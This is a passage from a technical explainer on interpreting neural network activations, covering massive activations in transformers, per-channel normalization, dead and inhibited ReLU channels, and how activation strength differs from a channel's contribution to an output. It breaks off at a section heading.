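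The next layer still receives the constant, and that layer's units may depend on it to stay on the correct side of zero. The clearest evidence that such constants have an effect comes from transformers, where they can be thousands of times larger than ordinary activations.

### Massive activations

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and image patches in a vision transformer. It represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the language model LLaMA2-7B. Each place in the list is a feature dimension, which is much like a channel but has one value per token instead of one per position in a map.

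Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of activation values are far larger than the rest. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest was 7,100, against a median of 0.3, and in LLaMA2-70B some exceeded 15,000. They call a value massive if it is larger than 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median of its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, such values occur in only two dimensions, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

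The largest values also hardly depend on the text. Over 100 passages of 4,096 tokens each, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141, or about 5.5 per cent of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1 per cent of the mean. Ranking the dimensions of a middle layer by their largest absolute value would therefore put the same two first for a recipe and for a legal contract. Ranking by the mean would partly hide them, since a single value of 2,557 adds only 0.62 to an average over 4,096 tokens.

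Sun and colleagues then set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual. Average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent in LLaMA2-7B and from 71.94 to 37.5 per cent in LLaMA2-13B, which is about what guessing would give. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero made no difference. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 passages left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.94 and 71.92 per cent.

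Together, these results show something a single ablation could not: the model depends on the values being large, but not on their varying with the input. They work like a bias. According to Sun and colleagues, they act in attention, the step in which each token collects information from other tokens. Tokens with massive activations attract most of the attention and add nearly the same amount to every other token. When Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with extra parameters that could supply this bias directly, massive activations did not develop, and the model predicted text as well as the ordinary version. As with rescaling, two models can perform equally well with very different activations.

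Later work supports the constancy in other language models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the representation of the token with the massive activation is nearly the same across tasks and stays stable in later layers. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) points out that every later layer could in principle subtract the large value, but none does.

Sun and colleagues found massive activations in two vision transformers, the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2. These activations occurred in fixed dimensions but at patches that varied from image to image, and their sizes were nearly constant over 1,000 images. Setting the two largest in CLIP to zero reduced accuracy significantly, but setting them to their averages did not. A third model, MAE, had no massive activations by their definition, but its dimension 927 was uniformly large across patches, which is a closer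 match to a channel that is high on every image. Language models also have dimensions that are large at many tokens, which researchers call outlier features. Sun and colleagues identified 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these had massive activations.

Image generators built from transformers also have massive activations. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) cites earlier work that found them in fixed dimensions at all positions of the image. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that their size depends mainly on how far generation has progressed, and that the text prompt has a negligible effect. Ranking the dimensions of such a model would therefore put much the same ones first whatever the prompt.

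Convolutional networks can also have massive activations. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) report them in ResNet18, where they grow gradually from layer to layer. Residual connections seem to carry them through the network, because without these connections large values still arose in early layers but mostly did not persist. There is less reason to expect this pattern in VGG-16, which has no residual connections.

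Fahradyan and colleagues also set the four largest activations of a small vision transformer to zero, which reduced its accuracy from 71.88 to 59.38 per cent. Setting four random activations to zero gave 71.72 per cent. This partly supports activation ranking, because the very largest values mattered more than the random ones. But the result concerns extreme values, and Sun and colleagues' comparison with averages suggests that such values matter for reasons that have little to do with the particular image.

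Massive activations are not always constant, and they can be essential in one model but nearly irrelevant in another. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) studied 25 models that take both images and text. Massive activations occurred on image patches in only ten of the models, and the share of images that produced them ranged from 1.7 to 100 per cent across those ten. They were also easy to create or remove. In one model, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range raised the largest value from 204 to 19,628 times the layer's median, but the model still answered "cheese". Across the ten models, yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93 to 100 per cent of such attempts. Preventing the large values from forming, partly or completely, left the outputs intact in eight of the ten models.

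### Comparing a channel with its own history

Rescaling multiplies all of a channel's values by the same factor. The factor therefore cancels if one compares the channel's value on the test image with its values on other images. This requires running a reference set through the network once, say 1,000 photographs, and recording each channel's activation strength on each of them. There are three common ways to make the comparison:

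- z-score = (value − the channel's mean) / the channel's standard deviation
- quantile = the share of reference images on which the channel's value was lower
- ratio = value / the channel's highest value on any reference image

Channel C's maximum on the test image was 5. Suppose its maximum was 1 on 600 of the 1,000 reference images, 2 on 300, 4 on 90 and 10 on 10. The mean is 1.66 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the z-score is (5 − 1.66) / 1.22 = 2.7. The maximum was below 5 on 990 of the reference images, which puts C at the 99 per cent quantile. The ratio to the largest reference maximum is 5 / 10 = 0.5. Multiplying all of the channel's activations by 10 would not change any of these three results.

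Channel A and a new channel, E, show where the measures give different results. A is always high, with a maximum of 7 on 250 reference images, 8 on 500 and 9 on the other 250. E almost never responds. It is at zero on 998 images and reaches 0.1 and 0.3 on the other two.

| Channel | Value on test image | z-score | Quantile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 25% | 0.89 |
| C | 5 | 2.7 | 99% | 0.50 |
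| E | 0.2 | 20 | 99.9% | 0.67 |

The raw values give the order A, C, E. The z-score and the quantile reverse it completely, and the ratio gives A, E, C.

The ratio corrects for scale but not for a constant part, so A still ranks first even though 8 is an ordinary value for it. The ratio also depends on a single reference image. If one of C's ten highest values had been 50 instead of 10, its ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and its z-score from 2.7 to 1.7, but its quantile would stay at 99 per cent.

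The z-score corrects for both scale and offset. But activations after ReLU are often zero with a few high values, and then the standard deviation doesn't reliably show which values are unusual. Channel E gets a z-score of 20 from a value of 0.2 because its standard deviation is only 0.01. Adding a small constant to the denominator would reduce such scores, but the channel's raw scale would then matter again, since 0.01 is small for one channel and large for another. Batch normalization already computes a z-score before it multiplies by γ and adds β, but that score is for a single position, not for the maximum of a map.

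The quantile is the most robust of the three because it uses only the order of the values. For the same reason, it can't distinguish C at 5 from C at 9, which are both at 99 per cent. Any value above the channel's previous record is at 100 per cent. Bau and colleagues used such a quantile to mark the regions where a channel was in its own top 1 per cent, so their channel labels don't depend on scale.

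All three measures work poorly for channels that rarely respond. If E had been at zero on every reference image, its z-score and ratio would require division by zero, and even a tiny positive value would put it at the 100 per cent quantile. A high score for such a channel may still be correct, because the channel could detect something rare that is in the test image. Two earlier responses are not enough to distinguish this from noise, so it makes sense to use a larger reference set, or to list channels with only a few responses separately.

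Dividing every channel by the same layer-wide figure does not make them comparable, because it leaves their order unchanged. It can also mislead when counting the channels or tokens above a threshold. Ngnawé and colleagues compared two published criteria for massive activations on the same images. One divides by the median size in the layer and flagged at most 1 per cent of image tokens. The other divides by the typical size within the token and flagged between 83 and 100 per cent of them in 21 of the 25 models. Rescaling each map separately for display, as MathWorks did, doesn't help either. Several of the tools that *ChannelExplorer* reviews also normalize channels before showing them, so the same caution applies to their pictures.

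Correcting for a channel's history also changes what the ranking measures. A value of 2,600 in the largest dimension of LLaMA2-7B has a z-score of only 0.3, although setting that dimension and a few other values to zero ruins the model. A normalized ranking puts channels with unusual values for this image at the top, and channels that are necessary but respond the same way to every image near the middle. Some channels will rank high whatever the image shows. If the test image is of the same kind as the reference images, about five of 512 channels will, on average, have values in the top 1 per cent of their own range.

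## What weakly active and average channels show

People who inspect the strongest channel on an image often add the weakest one and an average one. Both are harder to identify than the strongest, because ReLU can leave many channels tied at zero and "average" can be defined in several ways that lead to different channels.

### Ties at zero

In most layers of VGG-16, zeros are more common than positive values. In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) measured the share of each channel's values that were exactly zero after ReLU, over all positions in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The average share was lowest in the second convolutional layer, at 31 per cent. It was 70 per cent in the seventh layer, 87 per cent in the tenth and 93 per cent in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) also found, in variants of two popular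 convolutional networks, that the probability of a positive output was generally below one half in layers without residual connections and tended to fall with depth.

These are shares of values, not of channels. A map in conv5_3 has 196 positions, so an average channel has about 13 positive values per image. If every channel had 13 positive values on every image, no channel would tie at zero. If each channel were positive at every position on a few images and at none on the rest, about 477 of the 512 channels would tie at zero on a typical image. The true number is between these two and varies by image. It is easy to count and worth reporting next to the ranking.

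When channels tie for the weakest activation, software chooses between them in a way that doesn't depend on the image. A function that finds the smallest value usually returns the first match, so "the weakest channel" may just be the tied channel with the lowest index.

Hu and colleagues regard units that usually output zero as redundant. They removed those whose share of zeros was more than one standard deviation above the layer's mean. The first round removed 24 channels of conv5_3 and 619 of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses, fell from 88.4 to 85.9 per cent, then rose to 90.3 per cent after retraining. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training, which the full network did not receive. The initial drop suggests that at least some of the removed units mattered,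 even though they nearly always output zero. A zero on a single test image is much weaker evidence of redundancy than a high share of zeros over 50,000 images.

### Four reasons for a value near zero

Four quite different channels can look equally dark in a grid of activation maps. To tell them apart, it helps to split up the sum that enters ReLU. Beyond the first layer of VGG-16, a channel's inputs have already passed through ReLU and are never negative. Positive weights can therefore only raise the sum, and negative weights can only lower it:

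value before ReLU = bias + excitation − inhibition

Excitation is the sum of weight times input over the positive weights. Inhibition is the same sum over the negative weights, without the minus sign. The table gives invented values for the position where each channel receives the most excitation. The last column gives the channel's highest activation on 1,000 reference images.

| Channel | Excitation | Inhibition | Bias | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Highest on reference images |
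|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 9 |
| G | 9 | 9.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 9 |
| H | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| J | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The feature that channel F detects is absent, as when an airplane detector processes a photograph of a face. G receives plenty of excitation, but something else in the image cancels it. H has never responded to anything. J is responding quite strongly relative to its own range, but that range is so small that J looks inactive next to channels that reach 9.

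Values before ReLU don't separate F, G and H, which are all at −0.5. Splitting each sum into excitation and inhibition identifies G. Another test is to cover the part of the image that supplies the inhibition and run the network again. If G's inhibition fell from 9.5 to 2, its activation would rise to 7, whereas F would stay at zero even without any inhibition. Trying several covers is sensible because a cover can also remove excitation or add edges.

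Identifying H requires other images. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a paper on pruning, calls a neuron inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays that way. Dead units rarely recover because their pre-activations are well below zero, so a small change to their weights doesn't change their output. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent doesn't update their incoming weights.

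Rarer features require more reference images. A channel that responds only to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would respond to about one image in 1,000, so a random set of 1,000 images would miss that class 37 per cent of the time. A set of 10,000 would almost never miss it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses a stricter test for sparse autoencoder latents, the units of an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features. It counts a latent as dead only if it never activates across 100,000 inputs.

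J is active relative to its own range, since 0.02 is close to its record of 0.03. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, distinguishes dead units from dormant ones, whose activations are merely low. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) describes a common measure of dormancy, which divides a unit's average activation by that of its layer. J would probably count as dormant by this measure just because its scale is small. Activation thresholds also depend on scale, which differs between networks. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) counts a latent as active if its maximum exceeds 0.1 in one language model, Pythia-160M, but 100 in another, Apertus-8B.

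### Inhibition and maximally tense images

ReLU turns −0.5 and −50 into the same zero, so the difference never reaches later layers. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) infer in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that a channel's negative weights serve to cancel excitation that would otherwise make it respond to the wrong thing, rather than to produce large negative values. A duck's bill, for example, might excite a banana detector unless something else about the duck inhibited it.

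One way to study inhibition is to look at the images that give a channel its lowest values before ReLU. In the first layer of GoogLeNet, these look roughly like the images that excite the channel most, but with the colours reversed. In later layers, Hamblin and colleagues saw no clear relation between the most inhibiting and most exciting images. They showed 48 people six images that strongly excited a feature and asked them to pick, from nine others, another exciting image and the most inhibiting one. People found the exciting image well in early, middle and late layers, but they found the inhibiting one significantly better in the first layer than in the middle and late layers.

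Hamblin and colleagues therefore looked for maximally tense images, which strongly excite and inhibit a channel at the same time. They multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the channel's value with respect to that activation. When the earlier layer feeds the channel directly, each product is a weight times an input, as in the table. The positive products add up to the excitation and the negative ones to the inhibition. Tense images are those with the largest products overall among the images that leave the channel slightly below zero.

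The method assumes that the products add up to roughly the channel's value even with several layers in between. Hamblin and colleagues checked this on 20 class logits in several networks. The correlation was nearly perfect from most layers, but it weakened when the calculation started from pixels or passed through batch normalization.

Hamblin and colleagues tried the method on channel 379 of the GoogLeNet layer mixed3b, a channel that earlier researchers had identified as a curve detector. Plain patches of colour neither excited nor inhibited it, which makes them examples of an absent feature. Some tense images contained a curve at the preferred orientation in one place and an inhibiting curve in another. Others excited and inhibited the channel at the same place, which is harder to interpret because a heatmap marks the same region for both. For these images, the team synthesized one picture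 that exaggerates the excitation and another that exaggerates the inhibition.

They also built an "attribution atlas" for individual channels, which groups 10,000 images by how they excite and inhibit the channel and draws a synthesized picture for each group. The negative feature visualization for channel 9 of the same layer suggests that smooth, gradual variation inhibits it. In the atlas, this inhibition appears in images that also excite the channel, and it keeps the response moderate.

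Tension can come from interference between unrelated features as well as from a channel rejecting a look-alike. Networks may represent more features than they have units, an arrangement called superposition, which makes unrelated features interfere. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six inputs. With 12 hidden units, each input affected only its own output, but with fewer units, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs.

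GoogLeNet shows signs of the same interference. For 20 random channels per layer, the images that most activated each channel were nearly all different, but in deep layers the images with the most excitation and inhibition overlapped heavily. Some were among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 channels. Before concluding that an object suppresses a channel, a researcher should check whether the same image also produces strong excitation and inhibition in many unrelated channels.

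### Channels that respond to an absence

Inhibition also means that a channel can be strongly active partly because something is missing. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept in an image if adding the concept to that image would lower the unit's activation. Such a unit needs negative weights from whatever detects the concept, and a source of positive input, such as another concept or the bias. A biological example is the motion detectors in fruit flies, which are excited by rightward motion and inhibited by leftward motion. The images that most activate such a unit would show only the rightward motion.

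Hesse and colleagues look for the missing concept by searching for inputs that minimize the value before ReLU. Hamblin and colleagues object to such inputs because the network discards large negative values. Hesse and colleagues partly answer this objection by pasting low-scoring patches into photographs that already activate the channel, which in effect makes tense images.

Researchers took the 100 most activating images for each channel in the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a corner of each image. The average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with one of the channel's least activating patches. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, the figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The drop from the least activating patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG-19 and for 2,036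 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. It was also clear in an early block of ResNet-50 but smaller in the middle ones.

The size of the drop is more informative than these counts, because nearly any channel with negative weights has some input that lowers its activation. Part of the drop may also have no effect on later layers. With larger patches, VGG-19's average fell to −0.38. An average can't be negative after ReLU, so these averages include negative values that the next layer never receives.

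Hesse and colleagues therefore also tested the effect on predictions. They took images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the most important channel for each, and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the image's border. This changed 84 per cent of predictions, against 8 per cent for random patches. Most of that effect probably came from the patches adding evidence for other classes, because the figures fell to 8.2 and 3.5 per cent when they prevented any unit from rising above its original value. That is still a real difference, given that they chose the patches for only one channel per image.

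Missing concepts seem especially useful for telling similar classes apart. One ResNet-50 channel that was important for recognizing Border Collies responded to features of that breed, and features of Leonbergers inhibited it. A zero from such a channel on a photograph of a Leonberger would reflect the Leonberger's features, even though the channel's feature visualization shows a different dog.

A network can also learn to rely on an absence by mistake. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which all of the benign examples and none of the malignant ones contained a colourful patch. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. But when they put patches on the malignant examples instead, the network recognized only 17 per cent of them as malignant, apparently because it still used a missing patch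 as evidence of malignancy. Extending the correction to missing patches raised this to 43 per cent.

Low responses can be easier to interpret in the brain because many neurons are active by default. For *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), Karantzas, Franke and colleagues recorded from two visual areas of macaques and used the recordings to train models that predict each neuron's response to new images. Many neurons had a raised baseline activity, which one feature increased and a different one reduced. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) argues that the most activating images alone would capture only half of what such neurons encode.

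Most ReLU channels have no positive baseline, so ReLU hides any reduction below zero. Channels with a large constant part are exceptions. If a channel is at about 3 on nearly every image and at 0.5 on this one, something has probably suppressed it, and the drop is still visible after ReLU. A ranking of the layer might put this channel in the middle, which is a good reason to also compare its activation with its usual value on other images.

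### Meanings of "average channel"

If five channels have activation strengths of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 17, the mean is 4 and the median is 1. The channel nearest the mean is the one at 2, which is the second strongest. The median channel is the one at 1. The mean also depends heavily on the strongest channel. Without that channel, the mean would be 0.75, and the nearest channel would be the one at 1.

In a real layer, the channel nearest the mean and the median channel can be far apart in rank. Suppose half of 512 channels are at zero and the rest follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and a few high ones. About 155 channels would be above the layer's mean, so the channel nearest the mean would rank around 155th. The median channel would rank around 256th, where the zeros begin. If more than half of the channels are at zero, the median is also zero, and the median rule picks its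 "average" channel from the same tied group as the "weakest" one.

"Average" can also mean typical in behaviour, which can only be judged by looking at other images. A channel that activates at about 17 on every image is at its own usual level here, even though it is the strongest in the layer. A channel could also be average because it behaves like most others over many images. In conv5_3, such a channel would be at zero about 93 per cent of the time.

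A channel's most activating images may not show what it is responding to in the test image, whichever rule picked the channel. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a ResNet-50 channel that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. This channel could easily have a middling rank on a photograph of a dog, and its top images would not explain why it responded. Images that activate the channel about as much as the test image does are a better guide.

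Moderate and low activations also account for much of a channel's effect. Oikarinen and Weng removed ResNet-50's channels one at a time and measured how accuracy and error changed on each validation image. On average, the 100 images that most activated a channel accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect, while the half of the images that activated it least accounted for about 23 per cent.

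### Weak and average channels as a comparison

The best reason to inspect weak and average channels is to find out whether the strongest one is unusual. When the strongest channel on a photograph of a dog responds at the dog's head, that is interesting only if most channels in the layer don't respond there.

A related task provides some evidence that contrast helps. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people reference images for a GoogLeNet channel and asked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. People were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs as references and 82 per cent with synthesized images. In a second experiment, they tended to do better when they also saw the images that activated the channel least. This supports showing weakly activating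 images for one channel, and it seems reasonable to expect that showing weakly active channels for one image would help too.

One weakly active channel and one average channel make a poor control. The weakest channel may be dead, and almost any working channel looks meaningful next to a dead one. A single average channel is weak evidence about the rest of the layer. If 30 per cent of the channels respond at the dog's head, a channel picked at random has a 70 per cent chance of not responding there, which would make the strongest channel look special when it isn't. With 20 random channels, the chance that none responds there is below 0.1 per cent.

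A random sample also lets researchers estimate how common a property is. Borowski and colleagues used one to check whether their result depended on channels hand-picked for being easy to interpret. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels than on random ones, but the difference was not significant. With ten participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares 100 random sparse autoencoder latents with 100 random neurons from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and finds the latents significantly more interpretable on average. The comparison would have been invalid if the latents had been chosen for looking interpretable.

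The proportion of channels found to be interpretable depends on which channels are sampled. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* rates 30 random latents from each autoencoder, excluding dead ones. If 24 of the 30 had a clear explanation and a quarter of all latents were dead, about 80 per cent of live latents would be interpretable, but only 60 per cent of all latents. Excluding dead latents is reasonable if the researcher reports it.

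A random sample may contain few strong channels because they are rare. A stratified sample solves this by drawing from each part of the ranking separately. *InterPLM* (2024) does something similar with inputs. For each of 1,200 random latents from a protein model, it selects proteins from ten activation ranges and adds ten proteins that do not activate the latent.

For a layer of 512 channels with 200 at zero, a researcher could divide the other 312 by rank into four groups of 78, then draw five channels from each group and five from the zeros. Suppose none of the five zeros responds at the dog's head, and the numbers that do in the other groups, from weakest to strongest, are 1, 1, 2 and 4. That is 8 of 25, or 32 per cent, but zeros make up a smaller share of the sample than of the layer. Weighting each group by its size gives 78 × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 512, or about 24 per cent. With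 five channels per group this is a rough estimate, but it also shows how the property varies with rank, which three channels can't. Whoever judges the maps shouldn't know the ranks, since it is easy to see a dog's head in a map one expects to be important.

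## The difference between activation and contribution to the output

A channel's contribution is the part of a particular output for a particular image that a method assigns to that channel. It depends on the channel's activation and on how later layers use that activation, so the same channel can contribute a lot to one class and nothing to another. Researchers can only estimate contributions in most layers, but they can calculate them exactly in a linear last layer.

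### An exact case

Suppose four channels, P, R, Q and S, feed directly into a class logit. The network multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, with no bias.

| Channel | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Logit without the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| R | 7 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 8.5 |
| Q | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | −1 |
| S | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The contributions add up to the logit, which is 5. P has the strongest activation but the smallest effect on the logit. R has the second strongest activation, and it lowers the logit. Q contributes more than 5, but R's negative contribution cancels part of that. S has the weakest activation, yet it contributes four times as much as P. Someone who picked the top two channels from an activation ranking would therefore inspect one that barely affects the logit and one that lowers it.

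Here a channel's contribution is how much setting the channel to zero lowers the logit, so it measures the channel's importance for this logit. Rescaling a channel changes its activation strength but not its contribution.

ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet average each map of the last convolutional block over all its positions, then pass the averages through a single linear layer to the logits. A channel's contribution to a logit is its mean activation times its weight for that logit, so the mean is the natural measure of strength in that block. On a 7-by-7 map, a single peak of 8 with zeros elsewhere has a mean of about 0.16, so it contributes less than a uniform response of 1 with the same weight. This formula doesn't apply to VGG-16, where the last maps go through three fully connected layers with ReLU in between.

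### Contributions to a choice between classes

A high contribution to a class's logit doesn't necessarily help that class win. Suppose the four channels have weights of 0.1, −0.4, 1.5 and −1 for a rival class. Their contributions to the rival's logit are 1, −2.8, 6 and −1, which add up to 3.2. The original class's logit is 5, so it wins by 1.8.

Q has the same weight for both classes, so removing it lowers both logits by 6, to −1 and −2.8, and leaves the gap at 1.8. Q is the largest contributor to the winning logit, but it doesn't affect the choice between these two classes. Subtracting the rival's contributions from the winner's gives −0.5 for P, −0.7 for R, 0 for Q and 3 for S. Without S, the weakest of the four, the rival would win by 4.2 to 3. Q can still matter against a third class that gives it a lower weight, so any statement about a channel's contribution should specify the output,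 whether one logit or the difference between two.

Real networks also use the same response for several classes. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) collected activations from a million images in GoogLeNet and averaged similar ones. They then synthesized a picture of each average and estimated how much that average supports each class. In a middle layer, patterns that looked like windows strongly supported "fireboat", but they supported "streetcar" even more. Backgrounds of water or buildings distinguished the two classes better.

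Another pattern favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" although the class it supported most was "steam locomotive", apparently because air tanks and locomotives are both round, shiny and metallic. A third matched both the red stitching on a baseball and the teeth and mouth of a shark. When Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 images of the relevant class, and the network gave the intended answer for about two in five. Not every pair of classes yielded such a patch, but the successes show that the estimates reflected something the network uses.

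### Activation times gradient

Further layers usually lie between a channel and the logits, so no single weight connects it to a class. The usual substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes when the activation increases slightly. Multiplying activation by gradient at every position and adding up the products gives an estimate of the channel's contribution:

C_k = Σ a_k(x, y) · ∂logit / ∂a_k(x, y)

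In a linear last layer, the gradient is the weight, so the formula gives the exact contributions. In earlier layers, it estimates how much the logit would fall if the channel were set to zero, assuming the logit changes at a constant rate as the activation falls to zero.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, rank neurons by the absolute value of this product. That is reasonable for finding neurons that matter whether they raise or lower the score, and it would rank the four channels above Q, R, S, P. But it hides that R lowers the score, so a ranking for inspection should keep the sign.

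This calculation takes much less compute than removing channels one at a time, because one forward pass and one backward pass give the estimates for every channel. Melander and colleagues timed a version of it at 93 milliseconds per image for 16 layers of ResNet-50. Anyone who can compute an activation ranking can usually compute this one too, if they can specify which output to explain.

The method's weakness is that a gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose a channel has an activation of 8, and consider two ways the output could depend on it. A few ReLU units can produce either.

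| How the output depends on the activation | Output at 8 | Output at 0 | Activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises one for one up to 5, then stays flat | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at zero up to 6, then rises one for one | 2 | 0 | 8 |

In the first row, the channel produces the entire output, but a slightly higher or lower activation would not change it, so the estimate is zero. Researchers call this saturation. In the second row, the gradient is 1 at the current activation, and assuming it stays 1 down to zero activation gives an estimate of 8, four times the real effect. Both errors can occur in one layer, so the estimates can put the channels in the wrong order as well as get the sizes of their contributions wrong.

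Gradients are also noisy, because a small change to the image can switch ReLU units on or off and change the gradient abruptly. Carter and colleagues reduced this noise by using a smoother version of the max pooling gradient, which normally goes only to the largest value in each block.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient over a path instead of using its value at one point. It requires a baseline, a reference state to compare with the actual one. Let F be the output as a function of all the activations in a layer, a the actual activations and a′ those of the baseline. The contribution of activation k is

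IG_k = (a_k − a′_k) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a_k (a′ + α(a − a′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the activations move in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. In the saturated case above, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 for the first 5/8 of the path and 0 for the rest, so the contribution is 8 × 5/8 = 5. In the other case, the gradient is 1 only for the last quarter, so the contribution is 8 × 1/4 = 2. Both contributions match the actual change in the output.

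The method has a property called completeness, which activation times gradient lacks:

Σ IG_k = F(a) − F(a′)

The contributions of all the activations in the layer add up to the change in the output from the baseline, because they include every small change in F along the path. Software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps, so the sum is approximate. With ten equal steps, the saturated channel gets 4.8 instead of 5, and with fifty it gets 4.96. Melander and colleagues used ten steps, and Khakzar and colleagues used fifty.

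In deeper layers, even a good method that satisfies completeness can give a channel a contribution that differs from the effect of removing it. Suppose two channels, both at 5, feed an output that equals their sum but can't exceed 5. Removing either channel changes nothing, but removing both reduces the output from 5 to 0. Integrated Gradients divides the total fairly, giving each channel 2.5, while activation times gradient gives both zero.

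To apply the formula to a hidden layer, a researcher can either move the layer's activations in a straight line, as above, or gradually brighten the input image from a baseline such as black and track the layer's activations. Melander and colleagues used the second method. The activations then follow a curved path, because the layers between the image and the hidden layer aren't linear. Even a channel that is at zero on both the black image and the full one can have a nonzero contribution, if it activates partway and its effect on the output differs between when its activation rises and when it falls.

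The choice between activation times gradient and Integrated Gradients seems to matter more in early layers. Khakzar and colleagues used both to select neurons in VGG-16 and found that the selections overlapped more in later layers. This is expected because fewer nonlinear steps remain before the output.

### Zero or mean as the baseline

A contribution compares the actual output with the output when the channel is set to a baseline. The baseline can be zero, which turns the channel off, or the channel's mean over many images, which represents its usual response. The table below adds a silent channel, T, to the first example and gives each channel an invented mean.

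| Channel | Activation | Weight | Mean activation | Contribution from zero | Contribution from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| R | 7 | −0.5 | 7 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Q | 4 | 1.5 | 5 | 6 | −1.5 |
| S | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| T | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Each contribution is the weight times the difference between the channel's activation and the baseline. The contributions measured from zero still add up to the logit of 5. Those measured from the mean add up to 3.4, because the logit would be 1.6 if every channel were at its mean.

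Q raises the logit by 6 relative to the zero baseline but lowers it by 1.5 relative to the mean, because Q responds a little less than usual on this image. R lowers the logit by the same amount on an average image, so it doesn't explain what is different about this one. T has the largest contribution relative to the mean. It normally lowers the logit, so its inactivity here raises the logit by 3 compared with the average. An activation ranking would put T last, and a zero baseline would assign it a contribution of zero.

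Khakzar and colleagues defend zero as the baseline for neurons in ReLU networks because they take it to mean that the neuron's feature is absent. They consider this better justified than using black as the baseline for pixels, since a black pixel can be part of a feature that is present, such as a black cat. They also prove that a neuron at zero has a Shapley value of zero. The Shapley value averages the effect of switching a neuron on over every combination of the other neurons in its layer, and switching on a neuron whose value is zero changes nothing in any of them.

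The proof is correct, but it assumes that turning a channel off means setting it to zero. If a channel is high on every image, zero may be a value that the later layers never received in training. The clearest example is the massive activations in language models, where setting them to zero ruined accuracy but setting them to their mean did not. Zero seems better for finding what produced a score, and the mean for finding what distinguishes one image from others. A researcher who isn't sure which they want should calculate both, since this takes little extra computation.

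A neuron's zero contribution also applies only to the unmodified network. Removing active neurons can free neurons in later layers from inhibition, so that they become active. Khakzar and colleagues show how this affects pruning methods that look for a small set of neurons able to reproduce the network's response to one image. They kept 10 per cent of VGG-16's neurons for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. When they used a method they had designed to provoke the problem, about 69 per cent of the kept neurons had been at zero in the full network. With a published method, the figure was about 8 per cent. Selecting by contribution avoids such neurons because their contributions in the full network are zero. However, the experiment compares contribution with pruning, not with activation ranking.

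### Activations and contributions in ResNet-50

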